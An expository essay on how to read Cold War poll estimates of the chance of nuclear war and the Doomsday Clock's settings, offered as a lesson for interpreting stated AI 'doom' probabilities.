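# Cold War estimates of the chance of nuclear war, and what they teach about AI doom numbers

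## What a stated chance of nuclear war can express

From the late 1940s to the end of the 1980s, pollsters repeatedly asked the public how likely another world war was. In 1986 Gallup's international institutes put the question to people in thirty-three countries. Respondents picked a place on a scale from 0, meaning no chance of a world war in the next ten years, to 10, meaning one was absolutely certain to break out. In the United States 49 percent of respondents rated the chance at half or more, compared with 18 percent in West Germany. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1988) prints the full list of results and the wording of the question.

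Americans and West Germans were judging the chance of the same event, a world war in the coming decade. If anything, the West Germans had more reason for alarm, since the frontier between the two armed blocs ran along the edge of their country. So the danger alone cannot explain the gap between the two publics' answers. Different news, politics or moods might explain some of it. Translation might too, since Slemrod warns that "world war" may not have meant the same thing in every language. The question of what such numbers express has returned in the 2020s, as AI researchers and members of the public state their own probabilities that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe (the "doom number", or p(doom)). The nuclear polls are an obvious set of earlier answers to compare with these.

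### The Cold War background

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that followed the Second World War and ended around 1990. By 1986 the two superpowers held some sixty thousand nuclear warheads. Each relied on deterrence, the idea that neither would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Relations improved in the 1970s and then worsened. In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the Western alliance, NATO, decided to station new American missiles in Europe. President Reagan enlarged the American forces after 1981, and in September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Relations improved again under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in March 1985, met Reagan that November and in 1987 signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, though most of the warheads remained in place. Gallup therefore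 conducted its 1986 poll when relations had only recently begun to improve.

Gallup asked about a world war, not specifically a nuclear war. The difference was small for Americans, because more than 60 percent of them believed throughout the postwar decades that a world war would involve nuclear weapons. The 49 percent is the share of the American sample that answered 5 or higher, not a probability of war. It doesn't show how far above 5 those people went or what everyone else answered.

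### Four readings of "50 percent"

The plainest reading of an answer of 5 is that the person believes war is about as likely as not. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than fifty studies and separated people's beliefs about nuclear war from their feelings and actions. Perceived likelihood, meaning how probable people say the event is, belongs with the beliefs. The average estimate of the chance of nuclear war in respondents' lifetimes was one in three in a Pittsburgh sample and one in two in a Chicago sample.

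But a respondent could also answer 5 to express dread, to send a political message that somebody ought to do something, or to say "I don't know" politely. One answer can do more than one of these at once. Psychologists have studied each of them, though mostly for other hazards.

The case for feeling rests mainly on the affect heuristic. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) define affect as the goodness or badness that a person feels at the thought of something. They propose that people's mental images carry these feelings, and that people consult the feelings when they have to make a judgment because this is quicker than weighing evidence. Experts do this too. Members of the British Toxicological Society gave thirty chemical items, including aspirin and dioxin, a quick rating from bad to good. They then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth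 of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Every risk judgment should have been low at such doses, but the toxicologists gave higher risks to the chemicals they disliked, and 95 of 97 showed this pattern.

Time pressure seems to strengthen the influence of feelings on judgments of risk. People tend to see whatever they like as both safe and useful, so their ratings of risk and benefit run in opposite directions. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) had 54 Australian students rate 23 technologies and activities, and gave about half of them only about five seconds per item. The average correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 among the hurried students and −0.33 among the others, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. People answering a telephone poll are also hurried. But these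 experiments measured "risk", which covers how bad something would be as well as how likely it is, while Gallup asked only about likelihood, so applying the results to Gallup's polling requires an inference.

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Hsee and colleagues, 2001) separates feeling from judgment more sharply. It argues that people respond to a danger both by evaluating it and by feeling something about it, and that each response influences the other. In this account, evaluations depend on the probability and severity of the outcome, while feelings depend on how vividly a person can picture it and how close it seems, and barely change with its probability. If that holds for nuclear war, a person may dread it about as much at one chance in a hundred as at one in two, and a listener could learn almost nothing from a number based on that dread about which chance the person believes. But the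 account also allows a person to be terrified of war and still think it improbable, so it does not by itself show that feelings distort stated probabilities.

Availability is a different shortcut, which does not depend on feeling. People judge an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Hardly anyone remembers the use of nuclear weapons in war, so the examples have to come from films, documentaries and news, as Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024) point out in *Apocalypse now or later?*. An issue is salient when it comes to mind readily and often, for instance because the news is full of it. Greater salience does not always make nuclear war seem more likely, as one would expect from availability. Fiske reports that a much-discussed 1983 television film made people think about nuclear war far more but did not change the odds they gave it.

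The most direct evidence is for stated chances that mean "I don't know." When surveys ask for the probability of something fairly unlikely, such as dying of breast cancer, the answers often show a spike at 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the spike to people who say "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea. It appeared when respondents had to supply a number and vanished when the researchers showed them a scale with explicit options. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 people on probabilities expressed in words, in numbers or in both, and again found a smaller spike when the probabilities included numbers.

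Gallup's published figure counts everyone who put the chance of war at "50 percent or greater", so it includes people who chose the midpoint because they had no opinion. If 15 in every 100 Americans did so, to take an invented number, the share who really thought war at least as likely as not would be 34 percent rather than 49. Gallup's numbered scale probably drew fewer such answers than an open question would have, and they don't explain the gap between the countries unless Americans gave them much more often than West Germans. But nuclear war does invite such answers, because there is no run of past nuclear wars to count. A respondent in 1986 was closer to a juror, who can only ask how good the evidence is, than to a bingo player, who can think of the many draws that might occur. Psychologists call the juror's uncertainty epistemic and the bingo player's aleatory, and *Variants of uncertainty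 influence extremity of probability judgments* illustrates the contrast with much the same pair of cases.

There is little evidence that people use the number to send a political message. If they used it to sound an alarm, campaigners should give higher numbers. Fiske cites two studies in which antinuclear activists did, but a survey by her own team did not find this. Activists also picture nuclear war more often and in more detail, which could raise their honest estimates because events that come to mind easily seem more likely. In one of the studies she cites, survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also rated nuclear war as relatively probable, but they thought nobody could prevent it, so their estimates are hard to read as a call for action.

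Listeners can also infer a probability that the speaker never stated. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey about pandemic influenza. Most public health experts put the chance of the virus spreading efficiently at around 10 percent, while a group of technology experts, who were laypeople in this field, put it higher. The most likely explanation, according to the article, is that they saw the specialists' concern and mistook it for a high probability. With an expected death rate of 15 percent among those infected, a 10 percent chance was reason enough for concern. The public could have made the same mistake when physicists and generals sounded worried about nuclear war.

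Many people seem to have held their estimates of the chance of nuclear war loosely. In *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Plous describes surveying more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987 about the chance of a nuclear war between the superpowers. He first asked some of them whether it was greater or less than 1 percent, and others whether it was greater or less than 90 or 99 percent. Then he asked everyone for a best estimate. Those who had heard the low figure gave lower estimates than people who had heard none, and those who had heard a high figure gave higher ones. The figures swayed deeply concerned respondents as much as indifferent ones. If the estimates had been settled beliefs, or had been fixed by dread, they should not have moved so easily.

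### What would count as evidence of feeling

The affect reading is testable in two ways. If it is right, stated probabilities should change with people's mood even when the danger has not changed. People who worry more should also give higher numbers, and the same person's number should fall as the worry fades.

An experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, comes closest to a clean test of whether mood affects risk estimates. People who had just read a sad newspaper article gave higher risk estimates for floods, diseases and other causes of death than people who had read a happy one. The articles did not change the actual risks, so the difference must have come from mood. Outside the laboratory, the danger can change along with the mood. A Soviet invasion or a collapsed arms negotiation frightens people, and it may also make war more likely. When poll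 numbers rise in a tense year, the public may be more anxious or may be correctly judging that the danger has grown. An independent measure of the danger would show which, but Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls the likelihood of nuclear war highly uncertain. Comparisons between people who face the same danger at the same time are therefore especially useful.

If people who give a high chance of nuclear war are also worried about it, that is weak evidence that their estimates simply express dread. Worry could raise the estimate, but anyone with good grounds for thinking war likely ought to be worried too. High estimates without much worry count against the idea that the numbers are only dread, and in the 1980s this combination was common. Fiske compares the average American to a friend with cancer who knows that she has one chance in three of dying from it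 and seldom thinks about it. Survivalists expected war and reported no particular worry. Rendall, writing in 2022, similarly finds that the American and Russian publics assign nuclear war a surprisingly high likelihood, yet the threat still gets less attention than it deserves.

A recent panel study shows how hard the two explanations are to separate, even with good measurements. Lauriola and colleagues questioned 397 Italians in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and again in May and July. They asked separately how worried people were about a nuclear world war and how probable they thought one was. Both worry and perceived probability fell, and over the same months the Italian press ran far fewer headlines about the war. The public may have calmed down as the news moved on, but official nuclear threats had also become rarer, so a cool analyst would have lowered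 the estimate too. A more informative measure was how negative people's feelings were at the very thought of a thermonuclear war, which is affect in the strict sense. These feelings eased only a little, while the perceived probability dropped a good deal. The researchers concede that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that affect largely determines perceived risk. They suggest that people's feelings may be about nuclear war in general, while their probability estimates are about the current crisis.

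### From a ten-year chance to an annual one

Questions about nuclear war come with different windows, such as ten years or a lifetime, and one cannot compare the answers until they share a unit. The usual choice is the annual hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it h and suppose that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without war is then 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. If someone puts the chance of war within n years at P, that second quantity must equal 1 − P, and solving for h gives

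h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 50 percent chance of war in ten years corresponds to a hazard of h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7 percent a year. Dividing 50 by ten gives 5 percent, which is too low, because a 5 percent hazard each year gives only a 40 percent chance of war over ten years.

The time window matters a great deal. If we assume that the people in the Chicago sample had on average forty years left to live, their one-in-two chance comes to about 1.7 percent a year, and Pittsburgh's one in three to about 1 percent. "Fifty percent" within ten years therefore describes a yearly risk roughly four times as great as "fifty percent" within a lifetime. Probably few respondents worked this out, and anyone who would have said "fifty-fifty" to either question was not reporting a yearly risk at all. These calculations also assume a constant rate, which is a simplification. Someone who answered 5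 in 1983 may have thought the next two or three years were dangerous and the rest of the decade fairly safe, in which case a quiet 1984 and 1985 should have lowered that person's number much faster than a constant rate would imply.

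## What the public said about the chance of war, 1945 to 1988

Besides the time window, pollsters varied the event they asked about and the answers they offered, and small changes could matter a great deal. In late 1945 Gallup asked Americans whether the country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs, and 53 percent said yes, according to Lyons, in *Facing Fear in America*. That December the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an academic survey organization, told people that General Arnold and many scientists saw no real defense against a surprise atomic attack. It then asked whether they thought there was one, and only 11 percent said yes. Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, collected forty years of questions about defense against nuclear attack and found the answers extremely sensitive to wording, so polls about the chance of war need careful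 reading too.

### From Korea to Cuba

The longest early series began in October 1950, four months into the Korean War. Gallup asked whether "we are likely to get into another world war" in the next five years. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, prints twenty-one results up to 1965, including these:

| Date | Yes (%) | No (%) | Don't know (%) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
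| October 1950 | 65 | 20 | 15 | 2,981 |
| March 1951 | 76 | 16 | 8 | 1,368 |
| December 1952 | 54 | 27 | 20 | 1,421 |
| December 1954 | 50 | 31 | 19 | 1,446 |
| April 1957 | 35 | 49 | 17 | 1,689 |
| August 1959 | 19 | 56 | 25 | 1,463 |
| October 1959 | 31 | 32 | 37 | 1,396 |
| July 1960 | 47 | 39 | 15 | 2,760 |
| March 1961 | 32 | 50 | 18 | 3,508 |
| September 1961 | 53 | 34 | 13 | 3,440 |
| April 1963 | 24 | 58 | 18 | 3,252 |
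| June 1965 | 34 | 53 | 12 | 3,536 |

The wording of the questions varied. In the early 1950s interviewers usually asked first about the next year and then about the next five years. In April 1957 they opened with "Everybody hopes there will not be another world war" and asked for a best guess.

The share of people expecting war fell from three quarters to a fifth in eight years, and two years later it was back above half. Smith links the early peak to the Korean War and the later one to the crises over Berlin and the U-2, an American spy plane that the Soviets shot down. Those events plausibly made war more likely, so the rises don't show that people were answering from feeling. The jump between August and October 1959 is harder to explain. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had toured the United States in September, and relations had if anything improved. Yet "yes" and "don't know" answers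 each rose by twelve points. Perhaps one of Gallup's samples was faulty, or perhaps many people had no firm view.

Other researchers asked people to estimate the odds of war. S. B. Withey of the University of Michigan surveyed the public about civil defense in the early 1950s, and the average person put the chance of another world war at fifty-fifty. Fiske, who reports this, gives no time limit. The limit matters because people distinguished between near and distant dangers. At the turn of 1955, half of one Gallup sample expected a world war within five years, but only 11 percent expected one within a year.

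There are no national data on war expectations from the last and worst week of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. The closest substitute is a NORC study of two Illinois communities. NORC had interviewed residents there in the spring, and it reinterviewed 547 of them between October 27 and November 4. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week had risen from just over a quarter to 65 percent, but only 38 percent thought "there will be a war within the next few years". Twenty-eight percent said the crisis had raised the chance of war with Russia, and 45 percent said it had lowered it.

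Smith finds little sign in these interviews of the near-panic that popular accounts describe. The average score for negative feelings barely moved, from 5.7 in the spring to 5.8, and about 4 percent of the sample had done anything to improve their safety or chances of survival. This evidence is weakened by its timing. The two governments reached agreement on October 28, so most of the interviews probably took place after the worst was over, and some of the calm may have been relief. The study does show that people can have a danger on their minds without thinking it likely, since most people were thinking about the bomb and most of them still did not predict war.

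By April 1963 only 24 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years, and the 58 percent who did not were the largest such share in the series. Smith concludes that the outcome of the crisis reduced the fear of war. It is debatable whether it should have, since the crisis showed that the leaders would step back but also that they could get that close to war. Smith also points to the 5 percent who expected war within a year, the lowest figure of the two decades. That figure was probably low partly because Gallup put the one-year question only to people who had already said yes to five years. When Gallup asked the one-year question on its own in March 1966, with the Vietnam War escalating, 21 percent said yes.

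A Gallup poll from the month before the Cuban missile crisis shows how expectations of war related to support for an invasion of Cuba. Of 1,701 people, 51 percent thought that sending American troops to overthrow Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, would probably bring an all-out war with Russia. Among them, 19 percent favored an invasion, compared with 36 percent of those who thought such a war unlikely. The most natural explanation is that people opposed an invasion because they expected it to start a world war. The affect heuristic could also explain the pattern, since people who liked the idea of an invasion would have judged it less dangerous.

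### The quiet years

In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, and the subject soon faded from public life. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how disarmament groups collapsed and magazines lost interest. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only twenty-five turned up. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965. Meanwhile, both superpowers kept developing and deploying nuclear weapons rapidly.

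The likelihood polls suggest that many people still expected war. In June 1965, 34 percent of Gallup's sample expected a world war within five years, compared with 19 percent in August 1959, the same year that 64 percent called war the most urgent problem.

A second series shows the same pattern. Jiri Nehnevajsa of the University of Pittsburgh, who studied attitudes to civil defense for the federal government, converted answers from six national surveys into an index from 0 to 1. If everyone in a sample answered "fifty-fifty", the index would be 0.5. *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (Nehnevajsa, 1987) reports that the index for nuclear war was 0.456 in 1963, 0.423 in 1964, 0.432 in 1966, 0.415 in 1972, 0.469 in 1978 and 0.468 in 1987. The stated chance of nuclear war therefore hardly changed, even while it all but disappeared as a public issue. The series has a gap from 1978 to 1987,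 so it misses the tension of the early 1980s. The survey format also changed, from a scale of 0 to 10 in the early surveys to verbal answers in the later ones, to which Nehnevajsa assigned numbers.

Nehnevajsa's last two surveys show how much the choice of answers can matter. Late in 1978, interviewers visited 1,620 adults and asked how likely they thought "another World War--one where nuclear weapons would be used", with no time limit. *Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense* (Nehnevajsa 1983) gives this wording and notes that people saw a card with five possible answers, including "50-50 chance". About 29 percent chose "likely" or "very likely", 30 percent chose fifty-fifty, and 37 percent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". In May and June 1987, interviewers telephoned 1,595 people and offered only "likely" and "unlikely", though they recorded other answers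 if people volunteered them. In that survey, 39 percent said likely and 54 percent said unlikely. Comparing only the "likely" answers would suggest that the expectation of nuclear war rose by ten points, while comparing only the "unlikely" answers would suggest that it fell by 17. Nehnevajsa's explanation is that people who would have picked the middle had to choose a side.

### The rise after 1979

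Americans were expecting trouble before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. In November 1977, 45 percent told Gallup that they expected much international discord in the coming year. The share was 80 percent in a poll that ended on December 3, 1979, three weeks before the invasion but a month after Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

The most dramatic figure of the period, and one of the least certain, appears in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982). The paper cites an Associated Press/NBC News poll in which 76 percent of Americans thought war likely "within a few years", and later gives the window as five years. It cites the New York Times of December 22, 1981, as its source but gives neither the question nor the sample size. If the pollsters asked about war in general, this figure is not comparable with Gallup's March 1951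 figure of 76 percent for a world war.

Gallup's own results from these years suggest that the two questions differed. From 1981 to 1984, an average of 54.5 percent of Americans with an opinion put the chance of a world war within ten years at half or more. Anyone who expects a world war within five years must also expect one within ten, so the ten-year question should have produced the larger share. The figure was 52 percent at the end of 1983, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, and fell to 29 percent by 1989.

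Gallup also used verbal answers in 1983, this time about nuclear war. Fiske reports that roughly a quarter of the public said "very unlikely", a quarter "fairly unlikely" and a quarter "fairly likely", while the rest said "very likely" or had no opinion. She concludes that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. That reasonably describes the middle of the range, but the answers were too spread out to show a view that most Americans shared.

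The lifetime estimates from Pittsburgh and Chicago come from two local studies published in 1983. Fiske and her colleagues ran the Pittsburgh study by telephone, and Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw ran the Chicago study. Neither city represents the country, and the gap between one in three and one in two is another reason not to treat either figure as the national estimate.

### World war, nuclear war and the use of a bomb

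The polls sometimes asked about different events. A world war could remain conventional, a nuclear war could involve only two countries, and someone could explode a single nuclear weapon without starting a wider war. In surveys from 1946 onward, 63 to 79 percent of Americans assumed that any major war would be nuclear. Gallup asked more specifically whether an enemy would use the hydrogen bomb against the United States in a world war, and some 60 to 75 percent said yes between the mid-1950s and 1973.

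In his 1982 paper, Slemrod combined these answers with the five-year series and estimated that between a quarter and half of all Americans had thought a nuclear war likely within five years. He started from the claim that 40 to 65 percent of people with an opinion had expected a world war. Smith's fuller list, excluding the "don't knows", gives a much wider range, from 25 percent in August 1959 to 83 percent in March 1951. Multiplying the share who expected a world war by the share who thought it would be nuclear also assumes that people who expected a war were as likely as others to think it would be nuclear. If they were more likely to think so, more people expected a nuclear war than the multiplication implies.

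None of these questions covers a single bomb exploding in a regional conflict or a terrorist attack. Nehnevajsa came closest in 1987, when he asked about terrorists threatening a city with a nuclear weapon. The answers scored 0.456 on his index, almost the same as the score for nuclear war between the superpowers. Making such a threat is far easier than waging a war, so one would expect it to score much higher. Perhaps many people answering either question meant little more than that the event was possible.

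People also came to imagine a worse war. In Withey's surveys, 68 percent thought that the armed forces would give complete protection or at least prevent heavy damage. The share of Americans who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to 52 percent a few months after the missile crisis and about 70 percent by 1983. *Public mood*, a 1984 Foreign Affairs article, described a public that now believed the country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. If people's estimates of the chance of war had simply followed how terrible they thought it would be, those estimates should have risen. Yet Fiske judges that people thought war somewhat more likely in the early 1950s than in the 1980s. The comparison is rough, since Americans in 1951 were fighting Chinese troops in Korea and had good reason to expect a larger war.

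### Why "49 percent" is not a probability

The American result for 1986, 49 percent at 5 or above on Gallup's 0-to-10 scale, is compatible with very different average estimates.

Suppose each point on the scale stands for ten percentage points. If the 49 percent of Americans all answered 5 and everyone else answered 0, the average stated chance would be 0.49 × 50, or 24.5 percent. If the 49 percent all answered 10 and everyone else answered 4, it would be 0.49 × 100 + 0.51 × 40, or 69.4 percent. The same method gives a range of 9 to 50.8 percent for West Germany, where the share was 18 percent. Because the ranges overlap, the published shares do not prove that the American average was higher, though it very likely was. Slemrod repeated the analysis in his 1988 paper using each country's average estimate instead of the share, and reached the same conclusions.

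The cutoff can also exaggerate change. If a fifth of the public moved from 5 to 4, the reported share would fall by twenty percentage points, while the average estimated chance would fall by only two.

### One event, many answers

Slemrod gives two sets of results for twenty countries, each showing the percentage of people who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more.

| Country | 1981–84 average | 1986 |
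|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.5 | 49 |
| Spain | 48.7 | 22 |
| Canada | 43.0 | 34 |
| France | 42.2 | 24 |
| Ireland | 39.0 | 25 |
| Japan | 38.0 | 15 |
| Luxembourg | 36.4 | 18 |
| Belgium | 34.2 | 24 |
| Switzerland | 33.9 | 18 |
| West Germany | 33.8 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 33.2 | 14 |
| Australia | 32.3 | 38 |
| Denmark | 31.9 | 18 |
| Britain | 31.7 | 20 |
| Norway | 30.7 | 21 |
| Sweden | 30.3 | 15 |
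| Finland | 29.3 | 17 |
| Italy | 28.4 | 22 |
| Austria | 27.8 | 20 |
| Greece | 18.2 | 18 |

Elsewhere in the 1986 poll, the share was 49 percent among black South Africans and 33 percent among white South Africans. It was 45 percent in Ecuador, 43 in Chile, 42 in Colombia, 38 in Uruguay, 34 in Brazil, 32 in India, 30 in Argentina, 27 in the Philippines, 25 in Portugal, 19 in South Korea, 17 in Hong Kong and 15 in Turkey.

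The two columns may not have the same base. Slemrod left people without an opinion out of the 1981–84 averages, but he doesn't say whether Gallup left them out in 1986. If Gallup counted them, the 1986 figures are too low for a fair comparison. This could explain the entire fall in the United States. If one American in ten had no opinion in 1986, the share among the rest would be 54.4 percent, and there would have been no fall. It can't plausibly explain the changes in West Germany and Japan, because 47 percent of West Germans and 61 percent of Japanese would need to have had no opinion.

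Translation cannot be the main reason for the differences between countries, because countries that share a language also differ. In 1986 the figure was 49 percent in the United States, 38 in Australia, 34 in Canada, 25 in Ireland and 20 in Britain. In Spanish-speaking countries it ranged from 45 percent in Ecuador to 22 in Spain.

Exposure to the danger doesn't explain the differences between countries either. West Germany, Norway, Turkey and South Korea all lay on or near a military frontier of the Cold War, and none of them exceeded 21 percent. Ecuador, Chile and Australia, among the places farthest from the likely battlefields, were all at 38 percent or more. Distance should make no difference, since respondents everywhere were judging the chance of the same world war. If they were really answering a different question, such as how bad the war would be for them, people near the front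 should have given the higher numbers. People living there may have played down a danger they could not escape, or they may have followed East-West relations more closely and noticed the improvement sooner. The polls can't distinguish these explanations.

Language and geography also stayed the same between the two sets of polls, so neither can explain why the answers changed. Better relations between the superpowers might explain a general fall, but not why the figure fell 27 points in Spain and 23 in Japan, stayed the same in Greece and rose almost 6 points in Australia. Something must have differed from country to country and also changed within a few years. News coverage, domestic politics and the national mood all fit that description.

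Mood is the explanation that matters most for the affect reading, but national totals make it hard to test. Johnson and Tversky found that a sad newspaper story raised people's estimates of unrelated risks. A general sense of living in bad times could similarly have raised the answers in Chile, then under a military dictatorship, or among black South Africans in a year of violent repression. For the United States, we have a measure of one relevant feeling. Smith's *Red in the Morning* reports that the share of Americans expressing extreme dislike of the Soviet Union rose from about 23 percent in 1974–75 to 45 percent in 1982, then fell to 27.5 percent in 1986. If that hostility had been driving the war estimates, they should also have dropped sharply by 1986, but the American figure was still the joint highest in the world.

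## The Doomsday Clock, 1947 to 2026

The Doomsday Clock is the closest thing to an unbroken record of perceived danger during the Cold War, since no pollster asked the public the same question about war throughout the period. It is a picture of a clock face, set closer to midnight when the danger of man-made catastrophe is judged to be greater. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published it since 1947. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. Slemrod used the Clock as a yearly measure of how threatened Americans felt, assuming that its setting reflected informed opinion and that public opinion would be similar.

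### Who sets the hands

Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a physicist from the bomb project, drew the Clock for the cover of the Bulletin's first issue as a magazine. According to the Bulletin's FAQ, reprinted by Middle East Transparent, she considered using the symbol for uranium but chose a clock to suggest that little time remained to bring atomic weapons under control. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye", not because anyone had estimated the risk.

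The clock's setting first reflected a judgment in 1949. After news of the first Soviet atomic test, Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, consulted his colleagues and changed the cover from seven minutes to midnight to three. He decided every move until his death in 1973, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The board of directors then took over, consulting outside experts.

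Today the Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year. It consults a Board of Sponsors that included eight Nobel laureates in January 2026, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018) counted 19 members on the Science and Security Board, among them physicists, climate scientists, national security experts and a cybersecurity expert. The members debate the year's events and settle on a time. The Bulletin publishes their reasons at length, but the board uses no formula to convert those reasons into a number of seconds.

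### The settings

The hands have moved 27 times, according to The Manitoban's *The Doomsday Clock inches ever closer to midnight* (2026). The table lists the main settings and the reasons the Bulletin gave for them in its timeline and statements.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None (Langsdorf's design) |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
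| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | Superpowers avoiding direct confrontation; contacts between scientists |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1968 | 7 minutes | Wars in Asia and the Middle East; French and Chinese bombs |
| 1972 | 12 minutes | Treaties limiting missile launchers and missile defenses |
| 1981 | 4 minutes | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan; hardening American nuclear policy |
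| 1984 | 3 minutes | Near-total breakdown of superpower dialogue; American plans for missile defense in space |
| 1988 | 6 minutes | Treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korean nuclear test; fears about Iran; climate change |
| 2010 | 6 minutes | Copenhagen climate conference; new American-Russian arms talks |
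| 2018 | 2 minutes | Breakdown of order among nuclear states; inaction on climate |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, compounded by information warfare |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Failure of leaders to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Aggressive great powers; nuclear, climate, biological and AI risks |

The board announced the current setting, 85 seconds to midnight, on January 27, 2026, and has not changed it since. *85 Seconds to Disaster* (Angus, 2026) still gave that setting on November 29. Talker News expects the next announcement in January 2027 (*Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?*, 2026).

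Through 1991, the hands moved fourteen times, seven in each direction. They have moved thirteen times since then, always toward midnight except in 2010.

### Reading the Clock as a measurement

The Bulletin has never attached a probability or a time period to any setting, so a setting can't be converted into an annual hazard the way a poll answer can. Slemrod ran into this problem in 1982, when he wanted a number that rose with the danger. He subtracted the minutes to midnight from 17, a figure he picked arbitrarily to stand for no threat of war. That gave 15 when the Clock stood at two minutes and 5 when it stood at twelve, which made war three times as likely at two minutes. If he had picked 60 instead of 17, the ratio would have been 58 to 48, or about 1.2. In 1991 the directors set the Clock at 17 minutes, which made the chance of nuclear war zero on Slemrod's index, although more than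 40,000 nuclear weapons still existed in 1995.

People still read the clock's settings as quantities. *It Is 85 Seconds to a Midnight Global Catastrophe*, a 2026 column in Psychiatric Times, notes that Langsdorf chose seven minutes because it looked good, but in the same sentence treats the move from seven minutes to 85 seconds as a substantial percentage change in risk.

The Bulletin has itself compared the danger of different years. In an interview for Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, its representative said the group had thought 2018 as dangerous as 1953, and in 2020 the board called the situation more dangerous than at any time in the Cold War. But even read only as a ranking of years, with nearer to midnight meaning more dangerous, the Clock gives an odd result for the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It stood at seven minutes throughout, which would make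 that month safer than any from late 1949 to the end of 1959.

The Bulletin says, in an explanation reposted by Transcend, that its staff knew too little at the time about the standoff or how it would end. Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* adds that the Clock does not track threats from day to day. That is reasonable for a monthly magazine, given that the crisis lasted less than two weeks. But it means the Clock follows slower changes, such as treaties, new weapons and relations between governments. If most of the danger of nuclear war comes in short crises, the Clock will miss most of it.

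The board could now react faster, but it chose not to move the hands when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Bulletin told The Walrus, for *The Doomsday Clock*, that it reserves the right to move them at any time but had already taken the rising tension into account in 2021. In January 2023 the board moved them ten seconds forward, largely because of the war. The two decisions are compatible if the war turned out more dangerous than the board had expected, but because the clock has no scale, outsiders can't tell how much danger the board had already counted.

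The list of dangers has also grown. Lifehacker dates the change to 2007, when the board added climate change to nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin's account of that decision also mentions the life sciences and other new technologies. But in 1980 the editors had already cited "crises of resources" and growing irrationality in the conduct of states. By 2026 the statement covered "mirror life" (synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the usual checks on bacteria), the use of AI to design pathogens, and the rise of autocracy. Adding a danger to the list raises the total even if no single danger has grown. Some of the move from seven minutes to five in 2007 may therefore reflect a wider definition of doom, and the setting alone doesn't show how much. This makes the Clock's settings after 2007 close to useless for comparison with polls about war.

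The Clock has little room left to move toward midnight. Slemrod observed that the editors seemed to favor rare, large moves for public effect, and concluded that the Clock might lag behind events and then exaggerate them. This described the Cold War well, when the fourteen moves up to 1991 averaged about 3.4 minutes, but the six moves since 2017 have averaged 16 seconds. The 1949 move covered 57 percent of the distance left to midnight, compared with only 4.5 percent for the 2026 move. When the board moved the hands by a single second in 2025, it had to explain that even so small a move indicated extreme danger. There is more room in the other direction. The original drawing showed only the last part of the hour, but in 1991 the directors moved the minute hand outside it.

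### Events, the Clock and public opinion

Nearly all the reasons in the table concern events that had already happened. The invasion of Afghanistan, for example, first appears as a reason for the January 1981 setting, a year after it happened. Rabinowitch moved the hands to twelve minutes to midnight in 1963 only after the superpowers had signed the test ban. Little here suggests that the Clock gives advance warning of events.

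The Clock also didn't follow public opinion closely, though Slemrod had assumed it did. From 1953 to the end of 1959 it stood at two minutes to midnight, the closest it came during the Cold War. Over the same years, the share of Americans expecting a world war fell sharply. Rabinowitch moved the hands back to seven minutes in 1960, just as that share was rising again. The share fell after the missile crisis, months before the test ban and the Clock's next move.

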